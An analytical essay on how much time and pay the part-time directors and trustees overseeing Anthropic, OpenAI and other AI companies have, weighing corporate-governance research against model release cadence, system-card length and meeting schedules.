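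A board advises management and monitors it, and a director's other seats may affect the two jobs differently. A director who has seen ten companies go public can tell the eleventh what to expect in a short phone call. Checking whether management has hidden a problem takes time with that company's documents and staff, and experience elsewhere replaces only some of that time. In the later journal version, Field and colleagues reported benefits for all but the most established companies. The benefits were smallest among the Forbes 500, the largest US corporations, which probably need monitoring more than advice.

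AI developers have reason to want both advice and monitoring from their directors. OpenAI and Anthropic are young and could use experienced advisers, and Anthropic is about to list its shares. But outside oversight of their models is meant to ensure that someone can contradict management about risk, which is monitoring. The finding on young companies is therefore a good argument for having some well-connected, busy people on such a board, but a weak one for filling its safety committee with them.

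### What happens when a director's workload suddenly changes

Since about 2010, the stronger studies have used natural experiments, in which an event unrelated to the company under study changes a director's workload. The director's talent stays the same, so a change in the company's performance is more likely to come from the change in attention.

*Distracted Directors* (Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, 2014) used the deaths of directors to study how a director's workload affects share prices. When a director of company A dies, the surviving members of the same committees have to take over the work. Some of them also sit on the board of company B, which has lost nobody but now has a busier director. The study compared what happened to company B's share price with what happened at companies that also shared a director with company A, but one who had not sat on a committee with the person who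 died and so had less extra work.

The study covered 633 deaths of independent directors between 1988 and 2007, which affected 2,551 companies in company B's position. After sudden deaths, shares fell by 1.55% at companies whose director had to take over committee work, but did not move significantly at the comparison companies. The difference was 1.74 percentage points, or $174 million for a company worth $10 billion. It was larger when the shared committee was the audit committee, which probably has the most work, and when the director or the board was already busy. The 189 deaths of chief executives had a similar but somewhat stronger effect.

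A share price reflects what investors believed on hearing the news, and they may have been wrong, so Falato and colleagues followed the companies for longer. The loss in value tended to persist, the quality of reported earnings fell, and chief executives extracted more pay. These findings make it more likely that the directors really were monitoring less.

Mergers test the opposite change, which is closer to what a cap on directorships would do. When one company buys another, the target's whole board usually disappears, leaving its directors with one seat fewer. *Busy directors and firm performance* (Hauser, 2018) found that profitability and market-to-book ratios then rose at the other companies where these people were directors, and that the directors became more likely to join board committees. The gains were greatest where directors lived far from the company's headquarters, presumably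 because each meeting took more of their time. Shared directors are common enough for this to matter widely. Hauser reports that nearly 85% of the companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US listed companies, shared at least one director with another company in the index.

Daniliuc, Li and Wee (2021), in *Busy directors and firm performance*, repeated the study on a longer sample and confirmed the result, which is reassuring because findings in this field depend heavily on the companies and years chosen. They found larger gains when the company that disappeared was in a different industry. A director of two banks can use much of the same knowledge at both, so leaving one frees less attention than leaving an unrelated company would. Ljungqvist and Raff (2017), in *Busy Directors*, make a similar point with a formal model, in which extra work at one company can improve a director's monitoring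 of another if the two have enough in common.

Directors who leave one board do not always spend the freed time on their remaining boards. Research described by CLS Blue Sky Blog separated the effect of workload from that of connections and found that workload matters most for monitoring. It also found that directors who are also executives put less of the freed time into board work. If a director has a demanding job, giving up another board seat may mainly benefit the employer.

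### Distraction by other things than board seats

A director with one board seat can be overstretched too. Masulis and Zhang (2018), in *How Valuable are Independent Directors?*, studied S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2013 and looked for events that might seriously distract an independent director. These included major illness, winning a national or international award, and upheaval at another company where the director had an important role, such as executive or committee chair. The upheaval could be a merger, a misconduct investigation or the chief executive's departure. They counted a director as distracted if the event covered most of the company's financial year, or at least a quarter of it for illness.

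By this definition, about 22% of independent directors were distracted in a typical year. They were 1.2 percentage points more likely to miss at least a quarter of board meetings. They were also more likely to leave the board unexpectedly within two years, and they traded less often in the company's shares, which suggests they knew less about it. Masulis and Zhang then compared companies whose boards differed by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, in the share of independent directors who were distracted. Return on assets was 2.9% lower at the companies with more distracted boards. If the decline is proportional, as it appears to be, a company earning 10% on its assets would earn about 9.7%. The study's measure of market value, the logarithm of a ratio much like market-to-book, was 3.76% lower.

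Trouble at another company might only show that the director is bad at the job everywhere, so Masulis and Zhang repeated the analysis using only personal events and professional ones that did not reflect poor performance. The results were consistent. Other findings also fit the idea that distracted directors monitor less well. Accounting quality fell mainly when the distracted director sat on the audit committee. The effects were larger for directors who had not joined under the current chief executive, and absent for outside directors with business or family ties to the company, who are poorly placed to monitor management.

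Renjie and Verwijmeren, in *Director attention and firm value*, counted directors as distracted when a shock hit an unrelated industry in which they held another board seat. Distracted directors attended significantly fewer meetings, and their companies became less active and lost value. The paper interprets this as managers making less effort when nobody is watching. A frontier AI company with a distracted board seems more likely to move too fast than to stand still, so the drop in activity may not carry over.

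The natural experiments agree with one another more than the simple comparisons do, and they show that companies do somewhat worse when good directors lose time. But the effects are a few percent of company value, and most of the outcomes are financial. A board that let management release a dangerous but profitable model could improve every number used in these studies, at least until something went wrong. The results on earnings quality, executive pay and dismissals apply more easily to AI oversight, because directors had to examine or resist what management wanted. None of the studies measured whether busy directors miss risks to the public.

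These studies also measure changes at a given company, so they do not show how much time is enough. A director who goes from 30 days to 20 may do worse, but that does not mean 30 was enough.

### The evidence on banks

The results conflict for banks, the one industry where the law limits how many board seats a director can hold. Many studies exclude banks, as Fich and Shivdasani did, because regulation may change what bank boards do.

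Elyasiani and Zhang (2015), in *Bank holding company performance, risk, and "busy" board of directors*, studied US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 2001 to 2010, a period that includes the financial crisis. Those with busier boards had higher returns on equity and higher market values, and were less risky by several measures, including the risk of default. Talented directors may both hold more board seats and improve a bank's results, so Elyasiani and Zhang tried to separate the effect of busyness from that of talent. They estimated several equations together and used instrumental variables, which are factors that should affect how busy a board is but have no other influence on the bank's results. Such factors are hard to find, because almost anything that attracts busy directors to a bank might also affect its profits. A death or a merger at another company is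 a more believable source of change in how busy directors are.

By contrast, Mateus's study of 72 listed European banks found that those with more independent and busy boards had worse stock returns during the crisis. Banks with more banking experts among their supervisory directors did better. These are only correlations, but they fit the distinction between time and knowledge. A board of busy outsiders may lack both, and limiting the number of seats each director can hold gives them more time but not more knowledge.

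Kress argues in *Board to Death* that directors of the largest US financial institutions are too busy to do their job and that this could contribute to another crisis. Many have full-time executive positions, and most sit on at least one other company's board. He accepts that they learn useful things from these outside posts. His argument is plausible as a legal argument about what such boards need, but it does not settle the statistical dispute.

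The EU cap should have been a good natural experiment, because since 2014 it has forced some directors to give up seats for reasons unrelated to any one bank's performance. But researchers do not seem to have used it to measure whether oversight improved. The existing evidence is descriptive, such as a 2018 survey of the 25 largest European banks cited by Kenadjian. Their boards met 14 times a year on average, up from 11.4 in 2007, average attendance was 96%, and directors had fewer outside commitments. The cap may have had little to do with these changes, since supervisors were demanding more of boards in many ways during those years. More frequent meetings also don't necessarily improve a board's oversight of the bank.

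### Does pay bring directors to meetings?

Some overseers of AI companies serve for little or no money, so it matters whether directors respond to pay. They may not, because most are wealthy and the fees are small. In Ferris and colleagues' sample of large US companies from 1995, an outside director with one or two seats got about $1,060 per board meeting, or around $8,100 a year for nearly eight meetings. That was a little over a fifth of the director's cash pay from the company.

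US listed companies must name any director who attended fewer than 75% of board and committee meetings, so poor attendance is on the public record. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira's *Do Directors Perform for Pay?* (2008) found that directors were less likely to have attendance problems where the fee for each board meeting was higher, although the average fee was only about $1,000. The fee may not be the cause, because companies that pay more per meeting may differ in other ways, such as how seriously they take their boards. On the other hand, companies with poor attendance have a reason to raise their fees, which would make fees look less effective than they are.

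Adams and Ferreira's study is only indirect evidence about unpaid service, because it compared higher fees with lower ones among directors who were mostly paid. Someone who joins a nonprofit's board or becomes a trustee for no fee probably has another reason for serving, and may attend every meeting. The risk of absence is greater when paid work elsewhere conflicts with the unpaid post, because missing the unpaid body's meeting costs the person no money. A modest fee might help, at very little expense to a company of this size, but if the company paid it, an overseer might also become slightly less willing to upset management.

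A meeting fee also rewards only attendance, and a director who has not read the papers collects the same amount as one who has.

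## Who oversees the leading AI companies, and how much time and pay do they get?

Most of the outsiders who oversee Anthropic and OpenAI also have a demanding job elsewhere. Since 2025 they have included the chief executives of a drug company, a global health charity, a think tank and a question-and-answer website, as well as two university scientists. The hours they spend on oversight are much harder to find out than their pay. US securities rules require a listed company to publish what it pays each director and how often the board met, but not how many hours each director worked.

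### Anthropic's directors

Anthropic has seven directors. Before the company's public listing, common stockholders elected two, preferred stockholders elected one, and the trust elected four, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic (2026) priced its offering on November 18 at $83 a share for 980 million shares, about $81 billion in total, and trading began the next day. The co-founders now hold just over half the votes for the seats that the trust does not fill.

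The table lists Anthropic's directors and trustees in October 2026.

| Person | Role | Main job or background |
|---|---|---|
| Daniela Amodei | Chair of the board | Anthropic's president |
| Dario Amodei | Director | Anthropic's chief executive |
| Yasmin Razavi | Director chosen by investors | Partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital |
| Reed Hastings | Lead independent director, chosen by the trust | Co-founder of Netflix |
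| Chris Liddell | Director chosen by the trust, safety and risk committee | Former White House official |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director chosen by the trust, safety and risk committee | Chief executive of Novartis |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Chair of the trust | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security |
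| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | Fellow at the Brookings Institution, former Federal Reserve chair |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee | Professor of physics and astronomy at Harvard |

The safety and risk committee has only two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article on Anthropic's October filing. The committee in the *Caremark* settlement had four members, though its task was much narrower. Narasimhan also runs Novartis, one of the world's largest drug companies. He probably knows more than most directors about safety testing, because Novartis must show regulators clinical trial results before it can sell a drug. But if Novartis has a crisis, the committee could lose the attention of one of its two members.

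Two Anthropic executives also have a large role in the board's work. One of them, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). She also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose nominees, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder has most of the power to elect the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. The odd result, KSL reports, is that a trust meant to be independent of management makes it possible for a manager to join the nominating committee. At many listed companies, this committee also considers whether directors have taken on too many outside posts.

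The trust's majority on Anthropic's board lasted a few weeks. Anthropic announced it on April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Narasimhan, in a statement that Kingston quoted in a forum comment. Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned in May, and loops listed his seat as still vacant on October 7. His resignation left three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders. If they had split along those lines, the charter then in force would have let the chief executive break the tie, unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote.

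A vacancy of more than four months is weak evidence that the trustees were stretched, even though choosing directors is the trust's most important job. Boards often need months to fill less unusual seats, and a candidate for this one has to understand the company, be willing to take the post, and have no conflict of interest with a business that now sells to almost every industry.

The board will change again when most of the co-founders have left and their special voting share is gone. Its members will then divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms, KSL reports. Longer terms would give part-time directors more time to learn the business before they face re-election, but would also give investors fewer chances to vote out a director who neglects the work.

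### The trustees and their other jobs

Anthropic's trustees have had full-time jobs from the start. Four of the first five, whom Anthropic named in 2023, ran organizations as chief executive or interim chief executive. The fifth, Paul Christiano, had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Of the five, only Neil Buddy Shah is still a trustee. Terms last one year, and the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company said when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined.

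Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was a trustee from January 2026 until August, when he left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. During those months he also served on the Harvard Corporation, the university's highest governing body, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). His departure left three trustees for five seats, including Bernanke, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) had announced only on July 9.

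The trust was therefore short of people when it had an unusual amount to consider. Anthropic amended its charter in September, was preparing to go public, and was planning new voting rights for its founders that would affect their balance of power with the trust. Three people, one of them new, had to follow all this as well as the company's ordinary work on AI.

Stubbs took the fourth seat on October 21, leaving one open (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He is still a Harvard professor and sits on a faculty committee on generative AI. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense and technology. Less than three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, his dean announced that Stubbs was stepping down as the faculty's senior adviser on AI, a role in which he had helped Harvard get access to Anthropic's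 models. The Harvard Crimson does not report whether he left that role to make time for the trust.

Some of these people can find extra days more easily than others. Bernanke left the Federal Reserve in 2014 and no longer runs an institution. Shah and Fontaine each run an organization, and Shah also chairs the trust, which probably takes more time than an ordinary seat.

In its amended registration statement, Anthropic describes the trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current trustees cover the last three well, and Stubbs adds long experience with scientific evidence, but none is an AI safety researcher, as Christiano was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems a fair description of its members, but it is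 a weaker criticism if the trust's job is to choose good directors, since the directors can hire people who know the technology.

### What the trust can do

Accounts conflict on how much power Anthropic's trust has. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can fill the board and block important decisions. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, call its powers "significant but narrow" and identify only one major formal power, the right to elect most of the board.

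The narrower description fits the published terms better. According to loops, the steps that require advance notice to the trust include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Trustees who object, though, would have to persuade the directors they appointed, or replace them, before the company goes ahead. But the trust agreement was not public when either article appeared, so the trustees may have had a veto that the charter does not mention.

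Using this indirect power takes time. A trustee who gets two weeks' notice of a transfer has to understand the plan, discuss it with the other trustees and speak to the directors. If the directors refuse to act, the trustees need replacements willing to join a board in the middle of a dispute. The trust would be much better prepared if it kept a list of such people, but five part-time trustees would have to find time to maintain it.

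The trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with narrow administrative powers, according to a note in Morley and colleagues' 2023 account. It can presumably handle some paperwork for the other trustees, but not make judgments about AI or directors for them.

Since the listing, the founders have had more power relative to the trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. If so, the trustees' job could become much larger at a time nobody can predict, and a trustee who has enough time for it today may not then.

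### How much time the trustees give

The Financial Times and The Information reported in August and September 2026 that the trustees meet weekly, see Anthropic's leadership as often as every other week, and get notice of model launches. Weinberg and Pau add that they often attend meetings of the board of directors and advise on policy and safety. This is far more contact than most outside directors have with a company, since the boards of large US companies typically meet seven or eight times a year.

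The workload depends on how long the meetings last and how much the trustees prepare for them. If the trustees met for 90 minutes in 48 weeks of the year and each prepared for another 90 minutes, each would spend 144 hours a year. Twenty-four one-hour meetings with the leadership, each with an hour of preparation, would add 48 hours, bringing the total to 192 hours, or 24 eight-hour days, before any board meetings, travel or reading. A trustee on this schedule who also attended most board meetings could easily spend more than the 28 days a year that euro-area bank directors declare on average. But if the weekly meeting is a half-hour call for which nobody prepares, it takes only 24 hours a year.

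Even short weekly meetings let trustees follow up on a problem within a week, whereas directors who meet quarterly may have to wait three months. But trustees who see the leadership every two weeks get much of their information from the people they are supposed to help hold to account, and they may come to think of themselves mainly as advisers.

Anthropic has encouraged that view to some extent. In 2023 it wrote that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the trustees to concentrate on long-range issues, such as whether the company's leaders had incentives to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks and protect them from theft by governments. Part-time trustees can manage this more easily than reviewing each model, but they still need to know enough about individual models to notice when the incentives are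 failing.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's current structure dates from October 28, 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed it to reorganize on conditions that it accepted. Attorneys general supervise charities in their states, and both had been examining whether the plan protected the nonprofit's mission and assets. Under the conditions, only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can remove them at any time. When those directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

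The conditions give the most direct power to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models, and it can order safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The published terms for Anthropic's trustees give them no comparable power. The OpenAI committee can act without replacing anyone, so in practice its power depends on whether its members understand a model well enough, and early enough, to halt its release.

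The committee had four members when the new structure took effect. Its chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and co-founded Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI systems. He therefore had more relevant expertise than most outside directors of any AI company, but he also had a university department to run. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who was running the question-and-answer website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

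Kolter sits on the Foundation's board and, under the conditions, may not sit on the Group's. He may attend all meetings of the Group's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives the information that its directors regularly get, along with anything else they are given about safety and security. These strong information rights also create a great deal of work for him, because he has to follow the Group's board in addition to the Foundation's board and his own committee. Members of his committee who don't sit on the Group's board would have to rely on him for much of what he learns there.

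When the restructuring took effect, every director of the Foundation except Kolter was also a director of the Group, so the Foundation's board was supervising a board made up of almost the same people. The overlap saves time, because directors can learn about a model once and use the knowledge in both roles. An EU bank supervisor would count two such seats in one group as a single directorship. But the overlap also removes most of the benefit of a second board, since directors who missed a problem at the company are unlikely to discover it when they meet again as the Foundation's board.

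The Foundation also makes grants. It held about a quarter of OpenAI Group after the restructuring and announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against risks from AI. The board of a charity that size would normally focus mainly on grants, but OpenAI's part-time directors have to oversee the AI company too, and several had demanding jobs elsewhere. Bret Taylor, who chaired both boards, was running Sierra, an AI company he co-founded, and Adebayo Ogunlesi was running the infrastructure investor Global Infrastructure Partners.

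The Foundation must publish an estimate of its directors' hours, which listed companies do not have to do. US nonprofits file an annual tax return called Form 990, which lists the average weekly hours each director worked for the organization and for related ones. The figure resembles a bank director's declaration, but it covers a past year, so a director could base it on a diary. The form does not require this, and nonprofits often enter the same round number for every director.

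Even an accurate weekly average on Form 990 would not show when a director worked. A director who spent 40 hours on a model in the week before its release and 12 hours on OpenAI during the rest of the year would be listed as working one hour a week, and so would a director who joined a one-hour call every week and never looked at a model. The first director might have enough time to question a release, while the second might be more likely to notice a gradual change in the company.

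### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

The older technology companies have added AI oversight to the work of boards that already had plenty to do. At Microsoft, the environmental, social and public policy committee covers responsible AI, the company's term for its rules on safe and fair use of the technology. Alphabet has relied on its full board and its audit and compliance committee. In 2024 a stockholder proposed adding AI to that committee's charter, but the board opposed the change and the stockholders voted it down. Meta's audit and risk oversight committee covers the company's major risks.

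The audit committee is an obvious candidate to oversee AI because its members are used to asking whether management's controls work. But it is usually the busiest committee already, and companies tend to choose its members for their accounting knowledge, which is of limited use in judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

These boards oversee much more than AI. Microsoft's directors are responsible for an office software and cloud business with customers almost everywhere, and SpaceX's for rockets and satellites. A director of such a company could work 40 days a year for it and spend only a few of them on AI. Even a truthful declaration of time spent on the whole company is therefore a much weaker measure of AI oversight at SpaceX than at Anthropic.

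Directors at the founder-controlled companies also have less reason to spend the extra days. Weinberg and Pau report that Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares, and that SpaceX gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it went public in June 2026. Outside directors can still change a founder's mind, and they can resign in public if they fail, but some will conclude that another week of study would make little difference.

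Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic list their shares on Nasdaq, which has no equivalent to the New York Stock Exchange's rule on audit committee seats. Only the companies' own guidelines and investors' votes limit how many seats their directors hold on other boards, and at Meta other investors cannot outvote Zuckerberg.

### Are the overseers unpaid volunteers?

Anthropic's trustees hold no equity, but they are probably paid. Weinberg and Pau report that the trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, though one unnamed person familiar with the matter is thin support for that amount. Quartz (2026) wrote when Bernanke joined that compensation was "limited to time and service", which also implies that Anthropic pays something. Writers sometimes describe the overseers of AI companies as volunteers. For example, *the trust*, an unsigned web essay, says that Anthropic's trustees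 "draw no salary", but the evidence that they are paid is stronger.

That description was more accurate for OpenAI in its earlier years. Its nonprofit did not pay its outside directors in the years before 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They oversaw the company in their spare time, even after it had become one of the most closely watched in the world.

Outside directors of large listed US companies typically receive a little over $300,000 a year, more than half of it in shares. Anthropic's trustees seem to be paid in the same range, except that they get no shares. This is deliberate, because a director with a large holding becomes richer if a profitable model comes out on time, and the trust exists partly to give a role in governance to people who don't have that incentive.

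A cash fee can affect independence too, though probably less. Trustees face re-election every year, and the colleagues who vote on new trustees consult the company about them. Losing several hundred thousand dollars a year would matter to many professors and charity executives, even if not to a wealthy former official. Cuéllar's move from the trust to Anthropic's management raises a related concern, because a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason to avoid conflict with its leaders. Nothing in the reporting suggests this affected how Cuéllar acted as a trustee.

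The fees look generous for the time the reported schedule implies. If a trustee earned $300,000 for 30 days of work, the rate would be $10,000 a day, and at 60 days it would still be $5,000 a day. Anthropic could therefore ask its trustees for considerably more time without paying them more, but it is less clear whether people who run other organizations could provide it.

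## Can a part-time director keep up with training runs, evaluations and releases?

Anthropic released at least ten versions of Claude, its AI system, in the twelve months to early December 2026, or about one every five weeks. Tech Jack Solutions' *Claude Model Lineage 2026* (2026) covers the first six, which came out by June 9: three versions of Opus, one of Sonnet, a restricted preview called Mythos, and Fable 5. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 followed over the summer, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI and Google also update their leading models several times a year.

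The releases that matter most to a safety committee are probably the four in Anthropic's most capable class, which began with Mythos Preview on April 7. Anthropic first gave that model only to selected organizations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. It released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The four releases came 63, 84 and 69 days apart. Less capable models came out in between, including Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos Preview.

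The pace may now slow. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). But a pause in public releases doesn't reduce the number of models employees use internally, and overseers have to follow those too.

### How much there is to read

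The system card for Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, according to the blog gu-log (2026), and Anthropic published a separate risk report of about 60 pages on the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has about 210 pages, or roughly 65,000 words. The company also issues a Risk Report covering all its main models every three to six months. The August report has 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Google has usually published a short model card, with a separate report on dangerous capabilities for its strongest models.

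Reading all this takes less time than a director might expect from the page counts. The psychologist Marc Brysbaert estimated in 2019 that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, the Mythos Preview card, which has about 80,000 words, takes about 5.6 hours to read, the Fable 5.1 card about four and a half hours, and the August Risk Report about four.

A director can also skip a lot. In the Fable 5.1 card, the chapters on catastrophic risks, hacking, the safety of agents and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) fill about 107 pages, half the total. Much of the rest covers how well the model does coding, science and office work.

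These estimates assume that a director reads a system card as quickly as an ordinary book. Most directors would need much longer to read the Fable 5.1 card's sections on designing RNA sequences and on whether the model can control what it writes in its own reasoning.

### What reaches the board and when

Under Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), management makes most decisions about models. Company experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or release plans should follow. They send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and the trust only after they have decided.

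| Matter | Who decides | When overseers are involved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report and the plans that follow from it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust hear promptly afterward |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with other developers | Board and trust must both approve | Before the decision |
| Change to the safety policy | Board, in consultation with the trust | Before the decision |
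| Choice of outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Company, with the trust's approval | Before the decision; the company also consults the board |
| Use of a new model inside the company | Management | Trust through regular briefings; both bodies through a later Risk Report |
| Employee's report that the company broke the policy | Management investigates | Board promptly if the report is substantiated and the safety risk is material, otherwise quarterly |

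The second row covers the argument that a dangerous model adds little risk because competitors' models already pose the same danger. A company could use it to justify almost anything, so it makes sense that management alone cannot accept it. However, management also writes the analysis and would presumably be the first to judge whether the argument plays a "major role" in it.

The policy gives the trustees some help with reading Risk Reports. Since April 2026 they have been able to request an outside review, and they must approve the reviewers. But the company sends the report to a reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, then asks for comments within 30 days, so directors and trustees who respond quickly would not have the reviewer's opinion. Anthropic writes that it wants to reverse this order and may later require the change.

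Policy changes also take up the board's time. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and its rules require the board to approve changes. Some were small clarifications, but others changed the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. In 2024, the company wrote that because its best tests changed so often, having the board approve them in advance was less practical than asking for a general argument that a model was safe.

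OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework follows a similar sequence. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can then review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The conditions set by the attorneys general also allow the committee to halt a release. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework leaves the decision to internal governance bodies and does not assign a step to Alphabet's board.

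Overseers have the weakest role in decisions about models that employees use before release, or that the company never releases. In August Anthropic disclosed a model it calls Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions. Anthropic had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A director who followed only product launches would never have considered the model. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analyzed. It may not determine this until some time after employees start using the model.

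### A time budget

Suppose an outside director sits on the safety committee of a company that releases models as often as Anthropic does. The table gives estimates of the director's hours in an ordinary year and a demanding one.

| Task | Ordinary year | Demanding year |
|---|---|---|
| System cards for four major releases | 22 | 45 |
| Documents on six other releases | 6 | 24 |
| Three Risk Reports | 12 | 24 |
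| Briefings and questions on the major releases | 24 | 64 |
| Safety committee | 32 | 96 |
| Full board and ordinary company business | 96 | 96 |
| Travel and training | 48 | 48 |
| One serious incident | 0 | 40 |
| Total hours | 240 | 437 |

In the ordinary year, the director reads 80,000-word cards at 238 words a minute, spends an hour on each lesser release, and questions people for six hours about each major one. The committee meets eight times, and each meeting lasts two hours and requires two hours of preparation. The full board also meets eight times, and each meeting takes 12 hours including preparation. In the demanding year, the director reads at half that speed, spends four hours on each lesser release, and spends two full days with the researchers before each major one. The committee meets monthly, and each meeting takes eight hours. One incident takes a working week.

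Euro-area bank directors declare an average of 28 days a year, or 224 hours. At the largest banks, the average is 52.7 days, or about 422 hours. The ordinary year takes slightly more than 224 hours and the demanding year slightly more than 422. So the yearly total doesn't look like the main obstacle, at least for a director who gives an AI company as much time as directors of the largest banks say they give. Reading about models takes up only a sixth of the ordinary year and about a fifth of the demanding one.

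The result is sensitive to business unrelated to AI safety. If a stock-market listing or a big acquisition doubled the full board's work, it would add 96 hours, or 12 days. That work can also fall close to a release. Anthropic's *Announcements* page shows that the company introduced Fable 5.2 on November 9 and began presenting its share offering to investors the next day.

New laws could also add to directors' reading. Dario Amodei has proposed that companies complete a risk assessment every time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. If directors had to read those assessments, and their reading doubled, they would need another 40 hours in the ordinary year and 93 in the demanding one.

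A director who is not on the safety committee and reads only the summaries could skip nearly 100 hours of work. That would reduce the ordinary year to about 18 days, but the director could then say very little about any particular model.

Annual totals also don't show how unevenly the work arrives. In the demanding year, a director spends about 35 hours on one major release, with 11 on the card, 16 on questions and eight on the committee. Spread over six weeks, that is about six hours a week, which someone with another job can manage. But if the papers arrive a week before launch, the director needs most of a working week, which the chief executive of another company probably can't spare.

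### How long a problem waits for a meeting

A quarterly board meets about every 91 days, so if a problem arises on a random day, the next meeting is on average about 46 days away. The average wait is 23 days with eight meetings a year and three or four days with weekly meetings.

Uneven schedules lengthen the average wait between a problem arising and the next board meeting, because a problem is more likely to arise during a long gap than a short one. The average wait is the sum of the squared gaps between meetings, divided by twice the total number of days. With gaps of 60, 120, 60 and 125 days, it is 51 days, although the board still meets four times a year.

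Boards can also hold special meetings by phone within hours, so these averages matter mainly for problems that nobody considers urgent enough for a call. These include problems that management has misjudged, the ones that most need an outside director.

The time between final evaluations and release is probably much shorter than a quarter. Companies rarely publish the date testing ended, but the system card for Fable 5.1 allows a rough estimate. The model's knowledge extends to June 2026 and Anthropic released it on September 1, so the company had at most about three months to finish training, test the final version and decide whether to release it. The last test results may have been days or a few weeks old at launch.

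The next table shows the chance that at least one scheduled meeting falls within a given period, if meetings are evenly spaced.

| Length of period | Quarterly meetings | Eight meetings a year | Weekly meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% | 31% | 100% |
| 42 days | 46% | 92% | 100% |
| 60 days | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| 90 days | 99% | 100% | 100% |

A board that meets quarterly would usually not meet in a two-week gap between a model's last test and its launch. A 60-day training run would have a one-in-three chance of starting and finishing between two meetings.

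The other periods in the table match delays that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed or adopted. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a law requiring a company that develops a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the suggested wait as "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", with discretion for a government agency to extend it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage about this delay in full.

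Amodei wants to keep AI from speeding up its own development too much. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

The waiting period also gives part-time directors time to learn about a powerful model before the company relies on it for research. With a 90-day wait, almost any board could discuss the model at a regular meeting. Anthropic's trustees, who reportedly meet weekly, could do so even with a 14-day wait, but a board that meets quarterly would nearly always need a special meeting. The company could still release the model to customers during the wait, so directors who want time before a launch would have to ask for that separately.

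### Is it enough to judge a few well-prepared decisions?

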